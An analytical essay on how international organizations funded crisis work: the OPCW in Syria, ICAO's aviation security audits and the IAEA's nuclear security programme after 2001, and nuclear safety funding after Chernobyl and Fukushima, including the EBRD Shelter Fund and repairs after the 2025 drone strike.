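The OPCW's work in Syria began as an emergency response in 2013 and still depends largely on voluntary contributions thirteen years later. Governments paid quickly and generously to destroy the weapons Syria declared. Later work to find undeclared weapons and name the people who used them has been much harder to fund.

### Destroying the declared weapons

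On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that the OPCW oversees. The OPCW's Executive Council, a board of member states, ordered the weapons destroyed on 27 September, and the UN Security Council endorsed the order within hours. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October.

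The OPCW could move this fast because it didn't have to raise the money first. It initially paid from its regular budget, according to its *Request from the Director-General to States Parties for Voluntary Contributions* (2015), while it and the UN opened trust funds. The UN fund bought trucks, generators, fuel and other logistical support. The OPCW's first fund supported the joint mission the two organizations set up on 16 October. In November the Executive Council asked for another fund to pay for destroying the chemicals.

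The OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014) listed the contributions as they stood on 31 January 2014:

| Fund | Paid | Pledged but unpaid | Largest donors, including pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN trust fund | $7.0 million | $9.0 million | Japan $9.0 million, Netherlands $2.1 million, Russia and United States $2.0 million each |
| OPCW Trust Fund for Syria | €6.6 million | €2.1 million | EU €2.2 million, Japan €2.1 million, Canada and United States €1.5 million each |
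| OPCW fund for destroying the chemicals | €14.5 million | €27.9 million | EU €12.0 million, Canada €6.6 million, Japan €4.9 million, Germany €4.6 million |

Four months after the decision, the three funds had a total of $86.5 million in payments and pledges, but donors had paid only 42% of that. The earliest dated payment in the list is $500,000 from South Korea on 25 November, about three months after the attack. By the end of 2014, the destruction fund had received more than €48 million, exceeding the €42.4 million paid or pledged as of January.

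Donors kept control of their money even within the Syria operation. Seven of them, including Germany, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, first paid or pledged money to the general Syria fund and later authorized the OPCW to move their unspent balances to the destruction fund. The Netherlands moved €1.5 million this way.

The cash totals leave out some of the most expensive help. Denmark and Norway provided cargo ships to carry the chemicals out of Syria, and warships from China, Denmark, Norway, Russia and the United Kingdom protected them. The United States supplied the *Cape Ray*, a ship on which crews neutralized the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and Canada gave CAD 5 million towards that work. Italy offered a port for transferring the cargo. Germany agreed to dispose of about 370 tons of the resulting liquid waste, and the United Kingdom agreed to destroy two weapon ingredients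 at a commercial plant. A trust fund could not have bought all this on the open market in a few months, because few sellers offer services such as naval escorts.

Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, said in Arms Control Law's *Üzümcü* (2014) that money had never been a problem. He had an interest in presenting the mission as a success, but the contributions support his claim. Syria missed nearly every deadline for removing the chemicals, yet all those it had declared and sent abroad were eventually destroyed. The OPCW also verified that all 27 production facilities Syria had declared were destroyed.

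Conditions for fundraising were unusually good. The United States and Russia both wanted Syria's declared chemical weapons eliminated, and both contributed. The work also had a clear end point, which made it a fairly safe commitment for donors.

### The 2015 redesign

The work that followed was open-ended. Inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, and reports of further chemical attacks led the OPCW to send a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons. Neither the 2015 budget nor the existing trust funds covered this mission, which had cost €1.7 million by November.

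That was only about 2% of the regular budget, but the OPCW said it had put "severe pressure" on its finances. In late 2015 it therefore arranged two new sources of funding:

- **The Trust Fund for Syria Missions** takes only voluntary contributions. It covers the Fact-Finding Mission, the team checking Syria's declaration, the destruction of remaining production facilities, and inspections and remote monitoring at destroyed sites. It can pay for travel, danger pay, interpreters, medics, vehicles, offices and equipment.
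- **The Special Fund for Special Missions** takes unspent money from the regular budget. It pays for unforeseen missions at short notice, in Syria or elsewhere.

The Special Fund lets the OPCW pay for an emergency before any donor has signed an agreement. Its money comes from dues, so all members contribute to it indirectly, including those that would never donate voluntarily. But the fund grows only when the OPCW spends less than its budget, and if members pay their dues late, there may be nothing to transfer.

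Donors to the trust fund pay for extra missions, but these also rely on the OPCW's regular budget, which members' dues fund. The trust fund pays temporary inspectors to fill in for regular staff who go to Syria, but its list of permitted costs does not include those staff members' ordinary salaries.

The OPCW first estimated that the trust fund would need €7 million. By May 2026 donors had contributed or pledged €64.3 million, more than nine times as much.

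### The fight over attribution

The Fact-Finding Mission could establish that a chemical attack had happened, but it had no mandate for attribution, which means naming who used the weapons. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, a joint UN and OPCW body, did this from 2015 until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in late 2017.

Supporters of attribution then turned to the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018, a special session voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, exceeding the two-thirds majority the Convention requires. The OPCW then created the Investigation and Identification Team, which handles cases where the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the Joint Investigative Mechanism did not issue a report.

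The supporters put money for the team in the regular budget, so every member had to share the cost. They could have avoided another vote by paying for it entirely through the trust fund. In November 2018 the Conference approved the 2019 budget by 99 votes to 27 and rejected a proposal by Russia and China for a group to review the new mandate. Opposition shrank the next year, when the Conference approved the 2020 budget by 106 votes to 19. Russia voted against both budgets because of the team.

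Russia argued that the Convention set up the OPCW as a technical body with no power to assign guilt. It said that extending the OPCW's powers required a treaty amendment, which is much harder to pass than an ordinary decision. It also argued that assigning guilt was the Security Council's role, and that members should not have to finance an activity they considered illegal.

The team's supporters replied that the Conference may act on any matter within the Convention's scope, and that establishing who broke the ban on chemical weapons is plainly within it. The treaty's verification annex also supports their argument, because it requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report any information that might identify the origin of the weapons. The 2018 mandate uses similar language. The team passes its information to a separate UN body that prepares evidence for prosecutors, and does not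 try anyone itself.

I can't read the annex as a ban on attribution, but it is less clear that its drafters foresaw a standing team that names military units.

The argument about the Security Council is weak, because Russia had used its veto there to end the previous investigations. The objection to paying is even weaker, because dues would become voluntary contributions if a state could refuse to pay its share of any programme it had voted against.

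Russia objected to what the new money would pay for, not to all spending on Syria. It had given $2 million to the UN trust fund in 2013. The supporters' victory lasted, and the OPCW was still reporting on the mandate almost eight years later in *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). But the regular budget did not cover everything, and by 2025 the Trust Fund for Syria Missions was also supporting the team.

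### The special funds beside the regular budget

The Syrian crisis brought the OPCW new work and a Nobel Peace Prize, but no lasting real increase in its regular budget. That budget was about €70 million in 2013 and is €82.9 million for 2026, a nominal rise of 18%. Euro-area consumer prices rose by roughly 30% over those years, so the budget is now worth about a tenth less in real terms than it was before the Ghouta attack.

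Voluntary contributions peaked early. The averages below use the OPCW's running totals, which include pledges from 2015 onwards. They exclude the UN fund, the OPCW's smaller first fund and in-kind contributions, so they understate contributions in the first period. The adjustment for inflation is approximate.

| Period | Voluntary money for Syria | Average per year | Average per year in 2026 prices | Share of a year's regular budget |
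|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 and 2014 | over €48 million | €24 million | €32 million | 34% |
| November 2015 to July 2025 | €55.8 million | €5.8 million | €7 million | about 8% |
| July 2025 to May 2026 | €8.5 million | €10.2 million (annual rate) | €10 million | 12% |

In real terms, donors gave less than a quarter as much per year in the second period as in the first. Some decline made sense, because removing a declared stockpile costs more than sending small teams to investigate. But the OPCW did not move the destruction work into its regular budget, which in 2015 included no money for verifying the destruction of Syria's weapons and left the remaining trust-fund money to cover it.

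### After the fall of Assad

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the OPCW in. Its inspectors face a much larger task than the one governments paid for in 2013. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others. The new government has said it doesn't know what its predecessor left undeclared.

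On 1 June 2025 the OPCW created an Office of Special Missions, which took over the work of the declaration team, the Fact-Finding Mission and the Investigation and Identification Team. Four days later the OPCW asked its members for voluntary contributions. It estimated that its Syria work would cost €16.7 million for the rest of the year, including new offices in the country.

Donors had contributed or pledged €55.8 million to the trust fund since 2015, but OPCW reported in July 2025 that only €1.6 million remained and that another €5.6 million in pledges had yet to arrive. The organization found €6.0 million in its regular budget that it could redirect to Syria, but this still left it €3.5 million short.

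More governments then contributed, though in fairly small amounts. The fund's total rose from €57.75 million in August to €64.3 million the following May, according to two OPCW reports titled *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025 and 2026). Over the ten months from July, the number of states with contribution agreements, not counting the EU, rose from 23 to 34. In December the EU announced a further €4.45 million, according to The New Region's *EU bolsters OPCW efforts to dismantle Assad-era chemical weapons in Syria* (2025), though this also covers work on chemical weapons in Ukraine.

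The OPCW's estimates of what it still needed show how far ahead donors were willing to pay:

| Date of estimate | Still needed for 2026 | Still needed for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | €15.3 million | €14.3 million |
| December 2025 | €4.3 million | €12.5 million |
| May 2026 | €1.0 million | €12.5 million |

New donations were only part of the reason the gap for 2026 almost closed. *Letter dated 26 December 2025 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2025) forwarded to the Security Council a report forecasting that €9.1 million of the 2025 funding would go unspent until 2026. That amount equals most of the €11 million fall in the estimate between August and December. Air strikes on Damascus forced the OPCW to postpone one deployment in July 2025, and insecurity stopped its work in Syria again in March 2026. The gap for 2027 did not change between December and May.

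Russia continued to favour the destruction work. After the Executive Council agreed in October 2025 to allow faster destruction on site, Russia's representative said the task would need substantial money and expertise, according to North Press' *TOPCW approves accelerated closure of Syrian chemical weapons file*. But Russia was not among the trust fund's listed donors in May 2026. The Convention requires Syria to pay for destroying its weapons, though the OPCW has acknowledged that the country needs outside help.

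In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

More contributions followed that autumn. Denmark gave more than €800,000 and the United Kingdom €585,000, and Germany pledged €1.4 million in November (Hadawe, 2026, *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria*). Spain allocated €300,000 the same month (Alsaidi, 2026, *Spain allocates €300,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria*). The four contributions total about €3.1 million.

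Three days after the German announcement, the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the annual budget was missing. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributed the shortfall mainly to unpaid US dues and reported that it could halt the destruction work in Syria. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) put the arrears at about €20 million, more than six times the value of the four gifts. Dallafior ordered a pause in operations from 1 December to review the organization's plans for 2027. Donors had almost fully funded the Syria missions for 2026, but the missions still depended on the OPCW being able to pay its staff.

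## Aviation security audits and nuclear security after September 2001

The OPCW's trust funds paid for work in one country, and the first donors could expect that work to end. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used voluntary contributions to start two programmes with no end date. ICAO began auditing airport security around the world, and the IAEA expanded its help to countries that needed to protect nuclear material from terrorists. Both programmes were running within about a year. ICAO took more than nine years to move the core cost of its security work into its regular budget, and the IAEA still relies on donors for most of its nuclear security work.

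### From the attacks to the first audit

ICAO had security standards long before 2001, in Annex 17 to the treaty on civil aviation, but it could check compliance only in states that volunteered. According to ICAO, these checks had already found a significant shortfall worldwide. The September 2001 attacks made governments willing to act on it.

The timing also helped. ICAO's Assembly, which normally meets every three years, was in session within weeks of the attacks and adopted Resolution A33-1 in October. The resolution told ICAO's Council, a smaller group of member states, to consider an audit programme and call a conference of ministers. ICAO and ICAO (2004) give the dates of the steps that followed:

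| Date | Step | Time since the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | Assembly adopts Resolution A33-1 | Under 2 months |
| 19–20 February 2002 | Ministers endorse regular, mandatory audits of all members | 5 months |
| June 2002 | Council adopts the Aviation Security Plan of Action, which includes the audits | 9 months |
| July 2002 | ICAO sets up an audit unit | 10 months |
| November 2002 | First audit | 14 months |

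This was faster than planned, since the journalist Monica Dobie had reported in early 2002 that the audits would begin in 2003. ICAO could build on a similar programme for aviation safety that it had adopted in January 1999. The aviation news service FlightGlobal reported after the 2001 Assembly that the security audits would follow that model.

### What an audit involves

Four to six months before an audit by the Universal Security Audit Programme, ICAO sends the state an agreement to sign and a questionnaire about its laws and procedures. In the first round of audits, a team of four typically spent eight days in the country examining how the government supervised security and what happened in practice at a major airport. Over 90% of states had only one airport audited, while those with the most flights could have up to three.

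The audit team briefed officials before it left. ICAO then had 60 days to send a confidential report, and the state had another 60 to submit a plan to correct the problems. ICAO told other members which airports it had visited but not what it had found, although the audited state could share the results.

By 31 July 2004 ICAO had carried out 45 audits. Some audited states lacked the national programmes or procedures needed to supervise security, and some airports were using security plans that were out of date or still in draft.

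The audits were cheap. ICAO planned to spend a total of $8.5 million in 2005–2007 on 40 audits a year, according to its *Developments since the 33rd Session of the Assembly* (2004). That is about $71,000 per audit, including the cost of the Montréal office. The missions account for only $29,000 of that, or about $7,200 for each member of a four-person team. This could cover flights and hotels but leaves little for an experienced security inspector's wages.

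ICAO could keep the cost this low because governments lent the programme their own experts. By July 2004 it had certified 128 auditors from 63 states. With forty audits a year and four people on each, the average auditor would have had to travel only a little more than once a year. The governments got back officials who had seen how other countries protected their airports. ICAO's plan for 2005–2007 needed just ten professional and six support posts for the audits.

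### Who paid at first

The ministers approved a security plan with a minimum cost of $17.1 million for 2002–2004, of which about $15.7 million was to come from voluntary contributions. The plan included audits, training, guidance and help for states with weak security. The audits accounted for only $4.2 million, although news reports gave the full $17.1 million as their cost.

Soon after the conference, FlightGlobal reported that only the United States and Canada had pledged money. ICAO then suggested an amount for each state based on the scale it uses for dues, much as it did for its Strategic Fund in 2025. By September 2004, 53 of its 188 members had paid a total of $10.9 million, or 71% of what it had suggested for all members. The United States gave $3.7 million, about a third of the total, and together with Japan and France it gave 60%. France paid far more than its suggested amount,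 while Germany paid less than half. Most members gave nothing, even though the smallest suggested contribution was $9,250 over three years.

The fund's yearly accounts (ICAO 2007) show a less obvious problem. The amounts below are in millions of US dollars and cover the whole security plan. Receipts include earmarked contributions but not interest or transfers from other accounts.

| Year | Suggested contributions | Received | Spent | Unspent at year-end |
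|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 2003 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 2004 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| 2006 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 7.3 |

Each year, donors paid less than ICAO suggested, but the fund still ended the year with a balance larger than that year's spending. From 2002 to 2004, the plan cost $7.9 million, less than half of the $17.1 million that ministers had approved.

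In its 2004 report, ICAO nevertheless warned that it had not secured funding for the full cycle of audits, which was due to run until the end of 2007. The warning was justified, because the money it held covered less than two years of work and nobody was obliged to contribute more. Some of the underspending probably reflects the time needed to recruit and train people, but a secretariat that can't count on next year's contributions also has good reason to build up a reserve before it hires. By June 2007, ICAO had received less than $526,000 of the $5.35 million in contributions it had suggested for that year.

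### How the regular budget took over

ICAO had considered including some security costs in its regular budget for 2005–2007, but left them out because of its difficult financial situation. Instead, the 2004 Assembly endorsed a request for another $20 million in voluntary contributions. It also said the regular budget should absorb the plan "progressively, and as soon as possible".

The first large transfer came with the budget for 2008–2010. ICAO expected the security plan to cost $17.9 million over those three years and proposed to pay $8.6 million, or 48%, from the regular budget. It said this was the most the budget ceiling allowed. The audits got priority, with the regular budget covering about two-thirds of the audit section's $7.8 million.

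The remainder was due to move in 2011. In a paper for the 2010 Assembly, ICAO planned to bring the whole existing plan into the 2011–2013 budget and asked for no voluntary money for audits. It still sought contributions for new work, mainly helping states fix the weaknesses that auditors had found. More than nine years after the attacks, the Assembly agreed that the regular budget would cover the core activities.

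The programme still relied on donors after this. ICAO (2013) soon asked for voluntary contributions towards a new audit method, in use since 2015, that prioritises states by risk. ICAO (2025) says that its safety and security audit programmes have both become more dependent on voluntary money and contributions in kind, such as seconded staff.

ICAO's regular budget for 2026–2028 includes CAD 9.2 million for security audits, or 2.4% of the total, according to its *Budget of the Organization* (2025). The audit section's planned cost for 2008–2010 was CAD 9.0 million at the exchange rate ICAO used in 2007. The nominal amount has barely changed in 18 years while Canadian prices have risen by nearly half, so the programme has lost roughly a third of its funding in real terms. This comparison is approximate because ICAO now groups its costs differently. ICAO says that new demands, combined with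 years of zero nominal growth, left it with a "critical funding gap", and it lists the security overhaul of 2001 first among those demands.

ICAO also does fewer audits than it planned in the first cycle. It completed 84 from 2022 to 2024, or 28 a year, and 13 of those relied on documents alone. Lack of money is part of the reason, but states also asked to postpone about 30% of the audits, often too late for ICAO to schedule another country. The roster of 143 auditors is slightly larger than it was in 2004, but the United Kingdom was the only state to lend the programme an expert long term from 2022 to 2024.

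### The IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund

The IAEA also built on work it was already doing. Since 1995 it had helped countries assess how well they protected their nuclear facilities. This work is separate from safeguards.

In March 2002, six months after the attacks, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved an action plan with eight areas of work, including protecting nuclear sites, securing other radioactive material and catching smugglers. The agency set up a Nuclear Security Fund for voluntary contributions and an Office of Nuclear Security to manage the plan.

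Donors had contributed $36.7 million by mid-May 2005, or about $12 million a year, according to GAO. Between 2001 and March 2005, the IAEA sent more than 100 advisory missions to 43 countries and trained about 1,500 people. The missions worked much like ICAO's audits, with teams of international experts assessing a country's security and recommending improvements, but the IAEA sent them only to countries that asked.

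GAO found that voluntary contributions supplied about 89% of the IAEA's money for nuclear security. These contributions varied from year to year, which made long-term planning difficult. Donors had earmarked more than 94% of them in 2003, so the agency could not move that money to its most urgent needs. If donors had earmarked the same share of an average year's contributions, the IAEA would have had only about $700,000 to spend as it chose.

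US State Department officials also complained that the IAEA couldn't track how it used the fund or measure what the fund achieved. In response, the agency set up a system to monitor its spending, but GAO found that it still did not systematically measure results. The number of missions and courses is a measure of the IAEA's activity and provides little evidence of whether nuclear material was safer.

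### The 2009 budget deal

By 2009 the IAEA relied on voluntary contributions for about 95% of its nuclear security funding. The United States wanted a much larger regular budget. Barack Obama had promised during his campaign to double the IAEA's budget over four years, and his government was prepared to go well beyond a reported increase of 8% for 2010. Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom wanted growth closer to zero, according to World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal*.

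The Board settled on a 2.7% increase, which raised the regular budget by about €8 million to €318 million. It also agreed to move part of the cost of nuclear security into that budget. The Western governments all supported this transfer, including those that opposed a large increase. They had a financial reason to do so, because a government that already gives voluntarily saves money when other members share the cost through their dues.

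Countries with less developed nuclear industries were disappointed because they wanted more money for technical cooperation. The budget grew so little that extra spending on security left less for everything else.

The transfer changed the balance only slightly, and the 2026 budget still leaves about 85% of the nuclear security programme for donors to cover. That is better than the 95% of 2009 but close to the 89% that GAO reported in 2005. The programme has also grown much larger. It now needs about €43 million a year from donors, roughly four times what they gave on average in the fund's first three years, before adjusting for inflation.

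### Why permanent funding took so long

Both organizations could start quickly because each had an existing programme to build on and could borrow experts from governments. Neither needed a new treaty or had to wait for all its members to pay.

The budget calendar accounts for some of the delay that followed. ICAO's 2001 Assembly met too soon after the attacks to cost an audit programme and include it in the 2002–2004 budget. The next opportunity was the 2005–2007 budget, but ICAO did not take it, and moved only about half of the security plan into the following budget. The calendar therefore explains roughly three of the nine years between 2002 and 2011. It explains even less of the delay at the IAEA, which approves its regular budget every year.

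Budget ceilings were a bigger obstacle. In 2004 ICAO blamed its finances, and in 2007 it blamed the limit on its regular budget. The voluntary funds probably also made it easier to postpone the transfer, since members could do so without stopping any audits as long as ICAO had more than $7 million in the bank.

A more charitable explanation is that members wanted to see whether the programmes worked before committing to pay for them permanently. The timing at ICAO fits this, since the first large transfer came just as the first cycle of audits was ending. But ICAO attributed the delay to a lack of money, and its 2004 report described strong support from the states it had audited. The explanation is more plausible for the IAEA, given the State Department's doubts about measuring results, but the 2009 dispute there was mainly about the size of the budget and which programmes should benefit.

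ICAO probably went further than the IAEA because its audits apply to every member. Each state's dues help pay for checks on all the airports its citizens fly to, and the state is audited too. The IAEA's nuclear security work is closer to aid, since it goes to countries that request it, and members with little nuclear material may see less reason to share the cost. The audits also cost much less. While ICAO was moving them into its regular budget, the audit section needed only about $2.6 million a year, partly because other governments were lending it their inspectors.

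## Nuclear safety money after Chernobyl and Fukushima

After a nuclear accident, governments can pay to repair the damaged site, and they can pay the IAEA to help prevent accidents elsewhere, which it calls nuclear safety, as distinct from nuclear security. After Chernobyl in 1986, the IAEA's safety programme received a small increase within months. International funding to repair the site took eleven years to organize but eventually paid for €2.1 billion of work. After Fukushima in 2011, the IAEA again received only a modest increase, while Japan paid for its own clean-up.

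### The IAEA after Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet Union took two days to notify the IAEA officially. From 1981 to 1984, the United States had failed to interest other governments in a treaty on emergency help. After the accident, about 160 experts drafted two treaties in less than four weeks, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*. The convention on early notification, which obliges states to report accidents that could affect other countries, took effect on 27 October 1986. The convention on assistance took effect on 26 February 1987.

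Both treaties apply only after an accident. To prevent accidents, the IAEA had safety standards that states were free to ignore, and it sent Operational Safety Review Teams to power plants when governments invited them. Each team of experienced people, many of them managers from other plants, spent about three weeks at a plant and then wrote a confidential report with non-binding advice. The IAEA did not systematically check whether the plant followed it.

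According to the United Nations, IAEA Director General Hans Blix told the General Assembly that a "considerably expanded" safety programme would begin in 1987. The IAEA's *Expanded Nuclear Safety Activities* (1986) put the extra cost at $2.03 million for 1987 and $4.1 million for 1988. This was a real expansion for the safety staff. Review teams had visited six power plants in 1986, and the agency planned nine visits in 1987 and 17 in 1988. But the 1987 supplement was only about 1.4% of the regular budget, which the IAEA gives as $145.9 million.

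Only some of the money was new. The supplement added 17 professional posts to the regular budget in 1987, but the IAEA was already paying for five of them from its technical cooperation funds. The agency also saved about $400,000 that year by cancelling or postponing other work, including a symposium on severe reactor accidents.

The Board set a limit for the 1987 supplement in June 1986, and the General Conference approved the money in September, so members' dues could start paying for it in January, eight months after the explosion. Dues raised money quickly in this case because the amount was small and the annual budget vote came soon after the accident.

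The IAEA's total budget for 1988 rose by 0.6%, or less than $1 million. The safety supplement accounted for the entire increase, which still caused intense debate in the Board, according to the IAEA's conference records. The budget for 1990 had no real growth. In 1997 the agency spent $15.3 million on nuclear safety, 5% of its total spending of $313 million, according to GAO. It spent six times as much on safeguards. It is hard to tell how much safety spending had grown since Chernobyl, because GAO's figure for 1987, $16.9 million before the supplement, also covers work on nuclear energy.

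### Repairing the Chernobyl site

In 1986 the Soviet Union enclosed the destroyed reactor in a hastily built shelter known as the sarcophagus. After Ukraine became independent, it needed help to replace the sarcophagus with something safer.

The money came through the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which governments had founded to help former communist countries. The bank opened a Nuclear Safety Account in 1993, which later helped pay for a facility to store spent fuel from Chernobyl's other three reactors. The Chernobyl Shelter Fund financed the work at the destroyed reactor. The G7 led the initiative with Ukraine and the European Commission and announced the fund at its 1997 summit, according to World Nuclear News' *EBRD concludes Chernobyl Shelter Fund after almost 24 years*.

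Most of the money went into the New Safe Confinement, a steel arch 108 metres high and 162 metres long that covers the sarcophagus. It keeps radioactive material in and has cranes for taking the sarcophagus apart. Workers assembled the arch nearby and slid it over the reactor in 2016. Ukraine took charge of the arch in July 2019.

The whole programme cost 36% more than estimated in 2011, and the arch was four years late. The 2011 estimate was €1.54 billion, according to Pollution Solutions, and KHL's *New funds for € 1,5 billion Chernobyl shelter* gave 2015 as the completion date. The final cost was €2.1 billion, according to the EBRD's *Keys handed over for Chernobyl New Safe Confinement*.

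The EBRD had to ask its donors for money repeatedly. In April 2011 a conference in Kyiv raised €550 million for the Shelter Fund and the Nuclear Safety Account. By late 2014 the confinement was still €615 million short. The EBRD agreed to contribute another €350 million of its own money, and governments pledged about €180 million, reducing the gap to €85 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Chernobyl Shelter Fund gets $200 million funding boost*.

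By then the donors had little choice, because a half-built arch would not protect anyone. Germany held the G7 presidency in 2015, and its representative said there was "no responsible alternative to the completion of the project", according to the EBRD's *Chernobyl pledging event raises 180 million to close funding gap*. An IAEA safety programme is much easier to trim, since the agency can postpone a symposium or send out fewer teams.

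The EBRD's *Chernobyl Shelter Fund* reports that the Shelter Fund, which closed in 2020, received more than €1.6 billion from 45 donors, including all the G7 countries, Russia, China and small states such as Iceland and Estonia. The bank also lists €480 million of its own money for the confinement. NucNet's *USD1.6 billion shelter named as one of most 50 influential projects* (2019) puts the bank's contribution to the whole programme at €715 million.

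NucNet puts the programme's total cost at $2.3 billion. Over the 22 years between the fund's creation and the handover, that averages about $105 million a year, roughly seven times what the IAEA spent on nuclear safety in 1997.

### The Action Plan after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. In June ministers met in Vienna and supported stricter checks on nuclear plants but did not settle how to pay for them, according to *IAEA states for stricter nuclear controls, funding unclear* (2011). The IAEA's Board adopted an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety on 13 September, and the General Conference endorsed it nine days later.

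The plan covered 12 areas, including emergency preparedness, national regulators and international law. It asked states to carry out stress tests, which check whether a plant could withstand events such as an extreme earthquake or flood. It also called for more openness about safety problems and more IAEA reviews, and encouraged every state with nuclear power plants to invite a review team within three years.

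This was a more specific request than the IAEA had made after Chernobyl, but states could still refuse it. In the 1980s some members had suggested that states commit to regular reviews and that the secretariat tell the Board when a plant ignored its advice. In 2011 several European countries criticized the new plan for lacking binding commitments, though the Board adopted it unanimously, according to Trend's *IAEA member states approve nuclear safety action plan* (2011).

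The IAEA's General Conference raised the regular budget by 2.1%, plus 1.1% for rising prices, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. The secretariat had proposed 2.8%. The regular budget for 2011 was €314 million, so the 2.1% was worth about €6.6 million, shared among all the agency's programmes. Some of the increase may have been unrelated to Fukushima, because the IAEA drafts its budget early in the year.

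Director General Yukiya Amano was asking governments for extra money four days after the Conference endorsed the plan (China Daily, *IAEA seeks funds for post-Fukushima nuclear safety*, 2011). The plan came to rely heavily on voluntary contributions. According to NucNet, the IAEA's final report counted 68 projects with extrabudgetary funding across all 12 areas. The agency concluded that the plan had strengthened nuclear safety worldwide, although it was judging its own work. When the plan ended in 2015, review teams still needed an invitation to visit, and governments still regulated their own reactors.

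After Fukushima, governments did not create a fund like the Chernobyl Shelter Fund. The IAEA offered a team of experts to advise on decontamination, but the Japanese state and the plant's owner, TEPCO, paid for the clean-up.

### The drone strike on the confinement

On 14 February 2025, a Russian drone hit the New Safe Confinement, less than six years after Ukraine took it over. The strike made a 15-square-metre hole in the cladding, started a fire and damaged the cranes and ventilation, and the structure is no longer airtight. In December 2025 the IAEA found that the structure had lost its main safety functions, though its supports were intact, according to *Відновлення конфайнменту ЧАЕС* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site h.ua.

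The EBRD already had a place to collect money for repairs. The EBRD's *Making Chornobyl safe* explains that the bank had set up the International Chernobyl Cooperation Account in 2020 to plan for long-term safety at the site. The account paid for a study of the damage within weeks, but larger sums took much longer:

| Date | Funding | Time since the strike |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | €400,000 to assess the damage | 1 month |
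| April 2026 | €30 million agreed for the first stage of repairs | 14 months |
| 15 October 2026 | €260 million promised by the G7 | 20 months |
| 9 November 2026 | €303 million pledged by 14 countries and organizations | Almost 21 months |

World Nuclear News' *Emergency repairs for Chernobyl shelter 'might top EUR100 million'* reported an early estimate of more than €100 million for emergency repairs alone. When the G7 made its promise, EBRD (2026) put the cost of restoring the confinement at €500 million or more. The pledges EBRD (2026) announced after the November conference in Paris cover about 60% of that. They probably include much of the G7's €260 million, so adding the two figures would count some money twice.

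The EBRD hopes to start the main work in 2028 and finish by 2030, before corrosion weakens the steel. Possible donors for the rest of the money include the Gulf states and G7 members that have not yet contributed. Russia helped pay for the original shelter, but the bank doesn't expect it to pay for this repair.

### Why repairs attracted more money

Part of the explanation is that a 36,000-tonne arch costs far more than a visit by a dozen experts. In 1987, the IAEA budgeted only about $20,000 per review, excluding its own staff's salaries. Its safety work also cost little because its members gave it so little authority.

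After Chernobyl, Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory safety standards enforced by inspections. The United States and many other states considered this an intrusion on their sovereignty. US officials also feared that a binding standard would settle at the lowest level everyone could accept, and that inspectors would struggle to master so many types of reactor. In 1986, an IAEA working group of more than 170 experts concluded that mandatory rules were unnecessary. After Fukushima, the IAEA's 2011 Action Plan again left safety regulation to national governments.

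The US State Department thought that safety inspections would cost more than safeguards inspections, on which the IAEA was spending $38 million a year in 1986. Even at $38 million a year, mandatory safety inspections would have cost more than nine times the safety supplement planned for 1988. Over 22 years they would have cost about $840 million at 1986 prices, a little over a third of the cost of the Chernobyl programme, so they could have narrowed the gap considerably but probably not closed it.

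Donors may also prefer to pay for something they can see. Visibility probably helps with fundraising once a country needs outside help, but it doesn't explain much by itself. In 2015 the G7 presidency called the Chernobyl shelter a "visible sign" of the members' commitment to nuclear safety. The wrecked reactors at Fukushima were at least as visible, but no international repair fund followed, most likely because Japan could afford the work and Ukraine could not. In 2025, a visible hole in the Chernobyl confinement did not bring quick money either.

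Some donors may also have contributed to win contracts for their own companies. The American firm Bechtel led the original design of the arch, and a joint venture of the French firms Vinci and Bouygues built it. France also helped lead the pledging conferences of 2011 and 2026, though this may have been because it held the presidency of the G8 or G7 both times. Commercial interests may have made some large donors more willing to pay, but they are a poor explanation for the contributions of countries such as Iceland and Azerbaijan, or for the €480 million from the bank. Foreign companies could also have profited from an international fund for Fukushima, yet governments did not set one up.

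Repair money was also not part of the IAEA's internal budget disputes. With zero real growth in the agency's budget, more money for safety could mean less for other programmes. After Chernobyl, members without nuclear power worried about losing technical cooperation, while the nuclear-weapon states and some others worried about safeguards. The Shelter Fund had its own account at a different institution, so it took no money from either programme.

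Tight national budgets were another obstacle in 2011, when some European governments resisted a larger increase for the IAEA. But donors pledged €550 million for Chernobyl that April, weeks after the Fukushima accident and in the same economic conditions. Five months later, IAEA members agreed to a real increase of about €6.6 million a year for the whole agency.

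## Emergency health funds after Ebola and COVID-19

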